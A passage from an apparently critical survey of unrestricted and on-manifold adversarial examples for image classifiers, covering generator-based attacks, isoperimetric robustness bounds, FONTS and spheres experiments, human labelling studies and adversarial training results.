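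The classifier's bound is eleven times as high as the generator's, but this supports the argument less than it seems to, because a simpler calculation gives a better bound for both. Each output is a sum of m terms, none of which can change by more than εK, so no output can change by more than εKm. This limit is certain for any matrix with entries up to K, and it equals 12.8 for the generator and 78.4 for the classifier. Proposition 1 gives a weaker bound in both cases, so its square-root term, the only place where n appears, adds no information. The simpler bounds differ only because the classifier has about six times as many inputs.

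A higher upper bound does not mean that the classifier's scores change more, because a network can stay far below its bound and adversarial training is meant to keep the scores steady. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for a generator, because moving a pen stroke changes neighbouring pixels together.

Using the same ε and K for both networks is also a problem. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range for a pixel but a tenth of a standard deviation for a latent coordinate. An average change of 12.8 per pixel is also impossible in that range, so K = 1 can't be a sensible value for the generator.

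Finally, the bounds measure how much the outputs change, but not when the label changes. Closing the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9 by changing only a few pixels, while dimming the whole digit changes far more pixels and leaves it a 4. Song and colleagues say they have not rigorously proved the step from matrices to real networks. The crowd workers' labels are much better evidence that most of the attack images kept their class.

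### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues assume that a single generator g produces every image from a latent code z drawn from a standard normal distribution. This generator makes images of every class, so there is no intended class y. They assume nothing about the classifier f, which could be a neural network or human vision.

For an image x = g(z), the **in-distribution robustness** is the distance to the nearest output of the generator that f classifies differently:

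r_in(x) = min ‖g(z + r) − x‖ over all r with f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x).

If the second image can be any image at all, the same minimum is the unconstrained robustness r_unc(x), which is never larger than r_in(x).

The generator also has to be smooth. A **modulus of continuity** is an increasing, invertible function ω that limits how far the image can move when the code moves:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂) for all z and z′.

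In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt, so a step of length t in latent space moves the image by at most Lt. The number L is called the Lipschitz constant, and it is small for a smooth generator.

Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The main theorem states that for any classifier with K classes and any distance η,

P( r_in(x) ≤ η ) ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(aᵢ) ], with aᵢ = Φ⁻¹( P(f(x) ≠ i) ),

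where the sum runs over the K classes. If f assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, the right-hand side is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −ω⁻¹(η)² / 2 ).

With ω(t) = Lt and η = 2L, this bound is 0.83, so at least 83% of images have another image within distance 2L that f classifies differently.

### Why the boundary is always close

The proof works in latent space, where f and g together assign a class to every code. For the class 3, it starts with the set of all codes not classified as 3 and expands this set by a distance t in every direction. The expansion adds the codes classified as 3 that lie within t of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability that the expansion can add. Among all sets with the same probability, the one that grows least is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the original set has probability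 Φ(a), the expanded set therefore has probability at least Φ(a + t), so the added codes have probability at least Φ(a + t) − Φ(a). Adding these bounds over all classes gives the sum in the theorem, and ω converts the latent distance t into an image distance η.

For ten equally common classes, a quarter of all codes are within 0.158 of a boundary and half are within 0.363. These distances do not depend on the number of latent coordinates m, but the typical length of a code is about √m. With 100 coordinates, 0.158 is 1.6% of the typical length, and with 10,000 it is 0.16%. The theorem therefore implies that classifiers are fragile in high dimensions, as long as the generator stays equally smooth.

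A flat boundary is the best case for robustness. Fawzi and colleagues contrast it with a two-class checkerboard of unit cubes in latent space. With 100 coordinates, a step of 0.02 can change the class of at least 87% of codes in the checkerboard, compared with 1.6% for a single flat boundary through the middle.

### Bounds for trained generators

To get numerical values, Fawzi and colleagues trained two DCGANs (an early type of GAN for images), one on SVHN and one on CIFAR-10, each with 100 latent coordinates. The table shows the distance within which a quarter of the generated images change class, as a percentage of the typical length of a code or image. The limits apply to every classifier, while the measurements are for a ResNet-101 on SVHN and an adversarially trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

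| Distance | SVHN, limit | SVHN, measured | CIFAR-10, limit | CIFAR-10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In latent space | 1.6 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Between images, within the generator's range | 36 | 3.1 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Between images, any change allowed | 36 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.20 |

The real classifiers are within a factor of five of the limit in latent space, but between images the limit is about twelve times the measured distance, even if the search stays within the range. The isoperimetric step is therefore fairly accurate, and most of the looseness comes from ω, which is calculated as if every step went in the direction that changes the image most. A change of 36% of an image's length is also not a small perturbation. On SVHN, the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier far more robust than any that the group tested.

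The image limits are estimates too. Fawzi and colleagues sampled 100 codes and used gradient steps to look for the largest change in the image within a given latent distance. This search can miss the true maximum, so the real limit may be even higher.

The last two rows also show that the nearest image the classifier labels differently is usually outside the generator's range. A second theorem shows how to narrow the gap between unconstrained and in-distribution robustness. If a classifier first replaces each image with the generator's closest output and then classifies that output, its unconstrained robustness is at least half of its in-distribution robustness. But the defender needs an accurate generator and has to find the closest output every time.

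### If the generator is only approximately right

Fawzi and colleagues measure the mismatch between generated and real images by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that images would have to move to turn the generator's distribution into the real one. If it is at most δ and ω is concave, then on average over real images

E[ r_unc(x) ] ≤ ω( Σᵢ [ φ(aᵢ) − aᵢ Φ(−aᵢ) ] ) + δ,

where φ is the standard normal density. For ten equally common classes the sum is about 0.47. The guarantee is now about the average image instead of a share of images, and it allows any perturbation, including one that leaves the generator's range.

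The bound is useful only if δ is small compared with the images. Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate δ for their generators and ran their experiments on generated images. A generator with a tiny δ could still have a coverage gap, since leaving out something as rare as the dangling bicycle adds almost nothing to the average distance.

### Is a changed answer an error?

The theorem covers any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. If f were the oracle, which is never wrong, the theorem would still apply, and most images would still be close to one with a different label, but all those labels would be correct. Fawzi and colleagues recognise this and conclude that either small changes can alter what people see in most images, or a smooth generator with a very long latent code cannot describe natural images. They note that with 100 coordinates the limits are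 still large enough to avoid a contradiction.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions that researchers often mix up. With x as the original and x′ as the changed image, they are

- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ o(x);
- error region: f(x′) ≠ o(x′).

All three definitions agree if f classifies x correctly and the change does not alter the true class. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem uses the prediction-change definition, but unrestricted adversarial examples fit the error-region definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually cannot measure the error region because x′ has no label. A class-conditional generator supplies a label, but that label is only as reliable as the generator is at producing the intended class. Experiments with a known image set avoid this problem.

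Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree on generated images share perturbations that change both answers at once, which they offer as an explanation of why attacks transfer between models. The theorem allows the second classifier to be the oracle. If f is nearly always right, the theorem implies that most images have a neighbour at which both f's answer and the true class change, so f may be classifying that neighbour correctly.

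An accurate classifier must have a decision boundary wherever the true class changes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this fact to derive a lower bound without a generator. If the more probable class changes along a line segment, a classifier either gives the same answer along the whole segment and makes ordinary errors, or switches answers and has points near the switch that an attacker can push across it.

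### Counting only real errors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, repaired the definition. They use a separate generator for each class and count an image only if the classifier's answer differs from its true label. Let pᵢ be the share of class i, eᵢ the classifier's error rate on that class, and Lᵢ a Lipschitz constant that holds locally for all but a share δ of the codes. Then the share of images with a real error within distance ε is at least

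Σᵢ pᵢ Φ( Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ ) − δ.

The proof applies the same inequality to the set of errors. If ε/L is 1, δ is negligible and a classifier is wrong on 5% of images, then at least 26% of images lie within distance ε of an error. For an error rate of 1%, the bound is 9%, and for a perfect classifier it is zero. The bound is exact for the earlier example of a linear score, where a latent step of length 1.13 raised 1% to 12%.

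Zhang and colleagues then estimated this limit for an AC-GAN trained on MNIST and for ten ImageNet classes from BigGAN, a much larger GAN, with its images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained robust classifiers on generated images and attacked them with PGD, changing each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. The best classifier's accuracy under attack was 83.5% on the digits, where the estimated limit was 97.8%, and 49.1% on the ImageNet classes, where it was 81.8%.

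The calculation assumes a 15% error rate on unaltered images, which accounts for most of the gap between 81.8% and 100%. The geometry forces only about three more points of error, while the best classifier lost 34 points under attack. The true limit is probably even less restrictive, because the group estimated L from random neighbours of each code, which underestimates it. Their experiments also treat the intended class as the true label, so if the generator produces an image of a different class, that error could count against the classifier.

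Zhang and colleagues also applied the older theorem, by Fawzi and colleagues, to a GAN that produced all ten digits without class labels. This GAN had an estimated L of 27, compared with 8 to 10 for the AC-GAN on the digits 0 to 4. With that value, the theorem's bound exceeded 100% at every distance below 3, so it ruled out nothing at those distances. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claims of inevitable adversarial examples do not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the proofs do not explain the failures of current classifiers, because a weak upper limit doesn't show that a better classifier exists.

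The classifiers were much more robust when the search covered only the generator's outputs near each image than when it allowed arbitrary pixel changes. This agrees with the gap in the DCGAN measurements. However, the search is hard and may have missed some errors. The result is also weak evidence about the AC-GAN attack of Song and colleagues, which doesn't have to stay near any particular image.

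### Smooth generators and separate classes

A generator smooth enough for the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues to matter may model distinct classes poorly. A continuous generator fed with Gaussian noise has a connected range, so if it produces both 3s and 8s, it must also produce everything on some path between them. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the generator itself. Suppose a generator produces two classes equally often, and a gap of width D separates them. If the generator's Lipschitz constant L is ten times D, at least about 4% of its outputs must fall in the gap. This share grows as L decreases or the number of classes increases.

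Images in the gap between classes are generator label errors because they belong to no class. A good classifier would also put its boundary in this gap. Some of the nearby changes in the classifier's answer that Fawzi and colleagues guarantee may therefore involve images that people would reject.

To produce few such images, the generator has to change very abruptly. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how abruptly for two equally common classes that are each a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If their centres are a distance D apart, an exact match requires

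L ≥ σ · exp( D² / (8σ²) ).

When the centres are six standard deviations apart, L must be at least 90σ, whereas a single class needs only σ. For L = 90σ, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues guarantees only that a quarter of the images have a differently classified image within about 29σ, which is almost five times the distance between the centres.

A class-conditional generator like the AC-GAN avoids the problem by generating each class separately, and Fawzi and colleagues accept that such a generator is non-smooth across all the classes together. Salmona and colleagues also found that diffusion models could fit separate classes while the network at each step stayed fairly smooth. However, the theorem depends on the smoothness of the whole chain from noise to image.

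In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what kind of data would allow a robust classifier. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images come within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They proved that some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ + γ, even if an attacker can move every image by ε. They also proved a partial converse. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class has nearly all of its images in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels.

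A smooth generator with fewer latent coordinates than pixels always meets the volume condition because its range has zero volume. For its images, only the distance between classes matters. Pal and colleagues point to human vision as a sign that natural images may satisfy their conditions, and they stress that the earlier impossibility results still hold for data that is more spread out. Their general theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

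## Testing the idea where the true set of images is known

Nobody can compare a generator's range with the full set of legitimate handwritten digits or photographs, because no complete description of that set exists. But when a program makes the images, it defines the set and the class of each image. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built such a set from printed letters. They attacked classifiers by searching the true set directly, then repeated the attack with a trained generator in place of the true set.

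### Letters in a thousand fonts

The FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts. A program transforms each letter using six numbers: two for position, two for slant, one for size and one for rotation of up to 90 degrees either way. With 112 random transformations for each letter and font, this gives 1.12 million images of 28 × 28 pixels. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how turning or moving a letter affects the classifier's output, much as the AC-GAN search calculates the effect of changing z.

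The description of this set is exact, but it describes a program's output rather than human judgement. People would also accept an A in a font that isn't among the thousand, or an A with faint noise on it. Stutz and colleagues took the labels from the program and did not ask anyone to read the letters. This could matter for some classes, since an H turned by 90 degrees looks much like an I with serifs.

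### A definition without human raters

A manifold, in this context, is a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The FONTS images of one letter in one font form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values. Stutz and colleagues define an **on-manifold adversarial example** for an image x with label y as a changed version x̃, still on the surface, for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

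Here p(y | x̃) is the probability, in the true data, that an image exactly like x̃ belongs to class y. The most probable class replaces the majority vote of human raters. This is more lenient towards ambiguous images. If x̃ is a 3 in 51% of cases and an 8 in the rest, it counts as a 3, although few people would confidently call it one. The definition also leaves out images that never occur in the data, because p(y | x̃) is undefined for them.

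To see what the second condition does, suppose every image of class A is the number 0 and every image of class B is the number ε. An attacker who changes 0 to ε changes the output of any accurate classifier. The small-distance rule would count this as a success, but the definition doesn't, because ε always belongs to class B. Stutz and colleagues use the same reasoning to question a claim by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness can be incompatible, because the attacker in that argument may change the true class. Stutz and colleagues accept that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

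### Encode, shift, decode

The attack starts from a real test image x of class y:

1. Encode x to get its latent code, z = enc(x).
2. Add a random shift ζ, in which no entry is larger than η = 0.3 in absolute value.
3. Decode the result to get the image dec(z + ζ), and compute the classifier's loss for class y.
4. Change ζ slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cut any entry that has grown too large back to 0.3, and return to step 3. Stop when the classifier gives an answer other than y, or after 40 rounds.

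The attacker is looking for

max L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η,

where L is the loss that the classifier's training minimises. For the true FONTS set, dec is the program itself and z holds the six numbers that produced x, while the letter and font stay fixed. For a learned set, enc and dec are neural networks and z has ten entries, which the attack also keeps between −2 and 2. Random codes have a standard deviation of about 1, so a shift of 0.3 is fairly small.

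Unlike the AC-GAN search, this one stops as soon as it fools the classifier. Its success rate is the share of correctly classified test images for which the attack works, so failed attempts lower it. Stutz and colleagues relied on the generator to keep the labels of the attacked images correct, and nobody checked them. They also don't say how often the classifier misclassified the decoded image before any shift, which can happen because a learned decoder never reproduces x exactly.

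### One generator for each class

The learned sets come from VAE-GANs, which are VAEs with a GAN's discriminator added to make the images sharper. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for every class. A decoder trained only on 5s should turn any code near z into another 5, so the shift should not change the label.

For comparison, they also trained a single VAE-GAN on all the classes together. The codes for 5s and 6s then share one space with no marked border between them. Some images still crossed into another class even after the group lowered the limit on the shift to 0.1. When they trained classifiers on images made this way, test error on FONTS and EMNIST (a larger dataset related to MNIST) was slightly higher than with normal training, because some of the labels were wrong.

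Separate decoders make it less likely that an image changes class, but they can still produce malformed images. Stutz and colleagues point to an irregular "A" on FONTS and concede that the learned images are not always, strictly speaking, part of the true set. On CelebA, where the task was again to classify faces as male or female, they describe most of the on-manifold images as not very realistic and blame the VAE-GANs. They don't report the share of bad images for any dataset, although on FONTS they could have compared each image with the true set.

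An attack using the true program turns, slants or moves a letter, while one using the VAE-GAN makes smaller changes, often to the thickness of the strokes or to details. The VAE-GAN's ten-entry code has to describe a thousand fonts as well as the transformations, so changing the code can move a letter partway towards another font, which the attack using the true program cannot do. Two attacks that start from the same letter therefore explore different parts of the set, and a classifier that resists one might fail against the other.

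### Sampling around a real digit

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) had already described an attack that starts from real images and uses a single generator for all classes. Zhao, Dua and Singh trained a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled images, along with an "inverter", a network that returns the latent code of a given image. The attack draws 5,000 random codes within a short distance of that code, decodes them and runs the classifier on each result. If no label differs from the original, the attack widens the distance by 0.01 and tries again. Otherwise, of the images whose label changed, it keeps the one whose code is closest to the original image's code. The attack needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests.

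Only the closeness of the new code to the original keeps the digit in its class, and the search keeps widening until the classifier's answer changes. Against a perfect classifier, it would stop only once the digit had turned into another one. Zhao and colleagues assume that small shifts preserve the class and acknowledge that large ones may not.

In their main result, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, an early neural network, with 98.71%. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 classifiers, and the group suggests using distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. The ranking may well be right, but the share of false finds probably rises with the classifier's accuracy, as in the earlier example, so the images found for the best classifiers most need a human check.

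The human check was small and inconclusive. It collected 13 responses to each question about 20 digits, covering whether the altered digits looked handwritten and which of two altered digits was closer to the original. Respondents said the images that fooled LeNet looked handwritten 71% of the time, compared with 88% for the images that fooled the random forest. They were not asked which digit each image showed. In a second test, on photographs of churches and towers, some attacks turned a tree into a tower, so "tower" may be the correct label for those images.

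### How far the attacked images lie from the set

For FONTS, Stutz and colleagues could measure how far attacked images lie from the true set, and did so for 4,377 images from an ordinary pixel attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. For each attacked image, they searched for the closest transformation of the same letter and font, and took the Euclidean distance between the two. The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the distance was about as large as the whole perturbation. Images from the direct search have a distance of zero by construction.

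EMNIST has no such program, so the rough substitute was the flat subspace through an image's 50 nearest neighbours. The 3,837 images from the pixel attack again lay about as far from this subspace as the attack had moved them, while the 667 images from the VAE-GANs lay closer. In a variant of this measurement, the VAE-GAN images for some datasets were hardly distinguishable from unaltered test images.

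Stutz and colleagues conclude that pixel attacks leave the set at almost a right angle. That is probably correct, but nearly any change to the pixels would do the same, because a random direction in 784 dimensions has about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace and over 99% outside a six-dimensional one. They also argue theoretically that if training has made the loss about equally low everywhere on the set near x, moving along the set hardly raises the loss, so the gradient points straight out of the set.

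### More training data, fewer errors of both kinds

The group then trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST but less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the group suspects that the VAE-GAN images are not similar enough to real errors. The success rate of the pixel attack barely changed with more data. The pattern was the same for other network types and attacks.

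From this they conclude that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization". An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have come from the data distribution, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error, even if the test set does not contain it.

In one sense this is true by definition. But a low test error doesn't necessarily make the attack fail, because a few misclassified images can be close to many others, as the bounds for generated images showed. More training data could reduce both the test error and the attack's success without one causing the other.

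### What training on the attack images gained

If on-manifold examples are ordinary errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. In on-manifold adversarial training, the attack alters the training images, and the classifier learns the altered versions with their original labels. With the true FONTS program, this training lowered test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The benefit remained on FONTS when VAE-GANs replaced the true program. With VAE-GANs, the gain was still clear on EMNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA as the images became harder to model.

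The group recovered the gain on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST by replacing the generator with a search over rotations, slants, shifts and sizes of the real images. This also worked better than transforming the images at random. For these datasets, a short list of changes known to preserve the class was more useful than a learned set. None of the on-manifold training helped against pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks did, but on FONTS it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

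Part of the loss from a learned set comes from the encoding step. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) used CIFAR-10 to compare a GAN with a flow, a generator that is exactly invertible and so reproduces every image perfectly. Classifiers trained on attack images from the flow were about 10 percentage points more accurate on unaltered photographs than those trained on attack images from the GAN. However, a flow has a code for every possible picture, including static, so its range doesn't show which images are legitimate, and only the limit on the shift keeps the label correct.

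*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gets an exact set in another way, by defining it as the range of a StyleGAN. Its dataset, OM-ImageNet, replaces photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes with StyleGAN outputs, 69,480 for training and 7,200 for testing. Any search of the StyleGAN's range therefore stays within the set. This allows clean experiments on varied images, but they can't show how well the StyleGAN covers real photographs.

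### Two spheres

The FONTS experiments used at most 40,000 training images, so they don't show what happens when test error is close to zero. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies that case using points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to say which sphere a point is on. The attack takes gradient steps that raise the loss and rescales the point to its original radius after each step, so the true class cannot change.

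In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Random sampling alone would almost certainly have missed these errors. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

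Gilmer and colleagues explain this with an isoperimetric inequality, the same type of result that underlies the theorem on smooth generators. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

In 500 dimensions this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles how far away they can be. The networks the group tested came close to the limit. On this data, robustness depends on test error, as Stutz and colleagues found for FONTS, but an error rate far too low to measure with a test set can still leave errors close to most points.

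It is doubtful how much of this carries over to images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors on MNIST that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow far more robustness than the network achieved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

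Even on the spheres, a classifier does not have to make these errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect and robust classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. Two points on the inner sphere are typically about √2 apart, and the classifier links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above that. The points on the inner sphere then form one large cluster, while those on the outer sphere, which are further apart, remain isolated.

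### Are on-manifold errors ordinary errors?

Every point in the spheres dataset is clearly on one sphere or the other, so none corresponds to an ambiguous image. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that Gilmer and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues treat the classes as separate sets, although a 7 and a 1 can be indistinguishable even in MNIST. Neither group had a true boundary between the classes, so they could not check whether the classifier's errors were close to it.

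Squiggles, the researchers' own dataset, consists of small drawings of curves, and the task is to say whether a curve crosses itself. A differentiable program draws each curve from a latent code and computes its label, so the researchers could recompute the true label after every attack. If an attack made a curve cross itself and the classifier changed its answer to match, that answer counted as correct.

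They trained a network on 66 million of these drawings, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. The most effective of nine sizes of latent attack reduced its accuracy to 94.8%, while a pixel attack that was very hard to see reduced it to 12.86%. Larger latent shifts caused fewer errors because they often made the drawing easier to classify. The remaining errors tended to be closer to the true boundary than typical drawings, but further from it than ordinary test errors. This supports Stutz and colleagues' view that the errors are few and mostly borderline, although the attack still raised the error rate about fourfold.

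Kindermans and Staats also tested whether pixel attacks succeed because the altered images fall outside the set. They added random noise to the training images, which enlarges the set to include slightly altered drawings. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Learning the enlarged set takes more data as images get bigger, and the researchers do not expect the method to work at every image size.

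As *The dimpled Manifold Model* points out, the experiments by Stutz and colleagues used synthetic or small datasets. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) searched a more realistic set, half a million computer-rendered images of 3D objects with known ranges of camera positions and lighting. Starting from correctly classified images, they found errors within those ranges in 71% of cases by moving the camera and in 42% by changing the lighting. The average change in camera position was only 1.83%. However, the networks they trained on these images classified only 58% to 82% of random views correctly, even for objects from the training set, so errors close to correct views are to be expected.

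Their simpler experiment is a more demanding test of the claim. The data were points from two separate high-dimensional boxes, and the networks classified over 99% of random points correctly. But until the training set became very large, the search found an error near almost every point. Robustness required almost a hundred times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough.

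The errors lay in a continuous region next to the true class boundary, which is again consistent with ordinary errors. But test accuracy poorly predicted how easily an attacker could find them. When Madan and colleagues retrained a robust network on the same kind of 20-dimensional data, the attack succeeded on about a fifth of points or fewer with the original starting weights, but on 99% with new ones.

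Retraining on the errors did not help either. In 100 dimensions, the group added 20,000 of them to 100,000 training points, and the attack still succeeded every time. They explain that the errors come from the same distribution as the other training data, so adding them just makes the training set slightly larger. Stutz and colleagues did see a benefit on FONTS, possibly because they searched for new errors throughout training instead of adding one batch at the end.

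## Altering a generator's inner layers or weights

Most of the attacks described so far change only the latent code fed to the generator. A small change to that code can move an object, recolour it and alter its texture all at once, so the attacker has little control over what changes in the image. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, gained more control by changing values at each layer of the generator. Other groups altered the layers' outputs or retrained the generator's weights.

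### Style and noise at every layer

Poursaeed and colleagues used StyleGAN, a 2018 GAN that produces realistic, high-resolution images of faces, rooms and animals. In an AC-GAN, the random code enters at the first layer. StyleGAN's image-making network receives two kinds of input at every layer:

- **Style.** A separate network turns the random code z into a second code w, and each layer computes its own style values y from w. These values rescale and shift the layer's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a feature is present and how strongly.
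- **Noise.** Each layer also receives a grid of random numbers, which it scales and adds to its feature maps. These additions, written η, determine fine details that w leaves open, such as the exact position of single hairs.

The finished image is x = g(y, η).

A full-size StyleGAN has 18 layers. The first two work on a 4 × 4 grid, and the resolution doubles every two layers until it reaches 1024 × 1024. A change to one cell of the coarsest grid affects a large part of the picture, and every later layer builds on it. By the last layers the layout is fixed, so a change there affects only nearby pixels. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the early layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the late layers the colours and materials. An attacker can therefore choose what to alter by restricting the search to layers 1–6, 7–12 or 13–18.

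The search starts from an ordinary StyleGAN image. For each style or noise value, the classifier's gradient shows whether raising or lowering it makes a wrong class t more probable. The attacker then moves every value by a fixed amount in the helpful direction:

y ← y − ε · sign( ∂J/∂y )

η ← η − δ · sign( ∂J/∂η )

Here J is the classifier's loss for class t, and ε and δ are the step sizes. If the attacker will accept any wrong class, t is the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the starting image. The attacker can update y, η or both, and stops as soon as the classifier is wrong.

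The untargeted attack takes few steps, averaging 6.8 when it changed style and 3.7 when it changed noise on LSUN, a large collection of photographs of scenes and objects. With ε = 0.004, a style search of average length moves no style value by more than about 0.027. The AC-GAN search took at least 100 steps.

Changes to the noise are barely visible, while changes to the style can recolour a scene, alter a pose, or add and remove objects. Poursaeed and colleagues do not limit how much the pixels can change, and the altered images are far from the originals by the usual pixel measures. An attacker can also start from a real photograph by first searching for the y and η that reproduce it, but the result then depends on how closely StyleGAN can match the photograph.

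### How people judged the StyleGAN images

The human study covered 2,400 style-based and 2,400 noise-based images, with 200 of each kind for each of 12 classes (ten scene classes, cars and cats). Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label. That label matched the intended one for 98.7% of the style-based images (about 31 failures) and 99.7% of the noise-based ones (about 7 failures). Some of the failures were unrecognisable, and others looked like a different class.

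The AC-GAN attack reached only 85% to 90% in most tests. One reason for the difference is that the StyleGAN search starts from a better image and stays close to it. The StyleGAN generator may also have been unlikely to produce the wrong class. Standard StyleGAN has no class input, so the group presumably trained a separate network for each category, and a network trained only on kitchens is unlikely to produce a church.

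The choice of target classifier also matters. These classifiers had no special defence, and the search seems to have succeeded from nearly every starting image. That puts the classifier's error rate e close to 1 in the formula for false finds, so the false share is hardly larger than the generator's error rate r. Song and colleagues mostly attacked classifiers built to resist small changes, which are harder to fool. Since the data, generators and classifiers all differed, it is unclear how much each of these reasons contributed.

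In a second test, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They called 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based and 70.8% of the style-based attack images. With 2,400 images in each group, the 0.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 3.9-point gap probably isn't. Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how many of the test's 2,400 real photographs the workers called real, so it is unclear how close 74.7% is to the best possible score.

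The study left out faces, where the labels are most doubtful. The classifier had to sort CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity faces, into female and male. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that the attack made some women's faces more masculine and removed some men's beards. If such changes alter the classifier's answer, they might alter people's answers too. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), an extended version of the work, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues claim that coarse style changes do not alter the label, and give gender as their example, but they offer no human labels for the faces to support this.

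### A certified classifier, and training on the attack images

The group also tested 800 attack images of cars and cats on a certified ImageNet classifier by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues. This classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, returns the most common answer, and guarantees that the answer stays the same for any change to the image within a certain Euclidean distance. It correctly classified 63.1% of clean images, 37.8% of the noise-based attack images and 21.7% of the style-based ones.

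Poursaeed and colleagues write that their attack breaks the defence, but the defence's certificate, like the MNIST certificates, does not cover images so far from the originals. The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because they don't say whether the clean images were photographs or unaltered StyleGAN outputs. They also seem to have found the attack images by searching against a different classifier, because searching until the defended classifier failed would have brought its accuracy close to zero.

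For the 2021 version, the group trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean and attack images. They altered a few layers at a time to get more variety, and discarded any image that needed more than ten steps because it might look unrealistic. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Attack images, before | Attack images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
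| LSUN | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| CelebA-HQ | 95.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 76.4 |

Training on PGD images, by contrast, reduced clean accuracy on LSUN to 81.2%. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute their gain to the realism of the attack images. This fits with Stutz and colleagues, who found that on-manifold training helps when the generator is good. However, the gains are only about half a point, and Poursaeed and colleagues did not compare them with training on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN images, so the extra images alone may explain the improvement.

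Training on images from the AC-GAN search lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. The researchers attribute this to poor image quality. Wrong labels are another likely cause, since people disagreed with the intended label for about one in eight of those images.

The training also helped against attacks that were not used in it. The classifier averaged 42.1% accuracy over four such attacks, while the best rival method, which trains on attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity, averaged 36.5%. Each average leaves out that method's own training attack, so the two cover different sets of attacks. On the three attacks new to both classifiers, the StyleGAN method averaged 46.5% and the rival 43.0%. The StyleGAN method also had a large lead on clean images, where the rival scored 72.4%.

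### Retraining the generator

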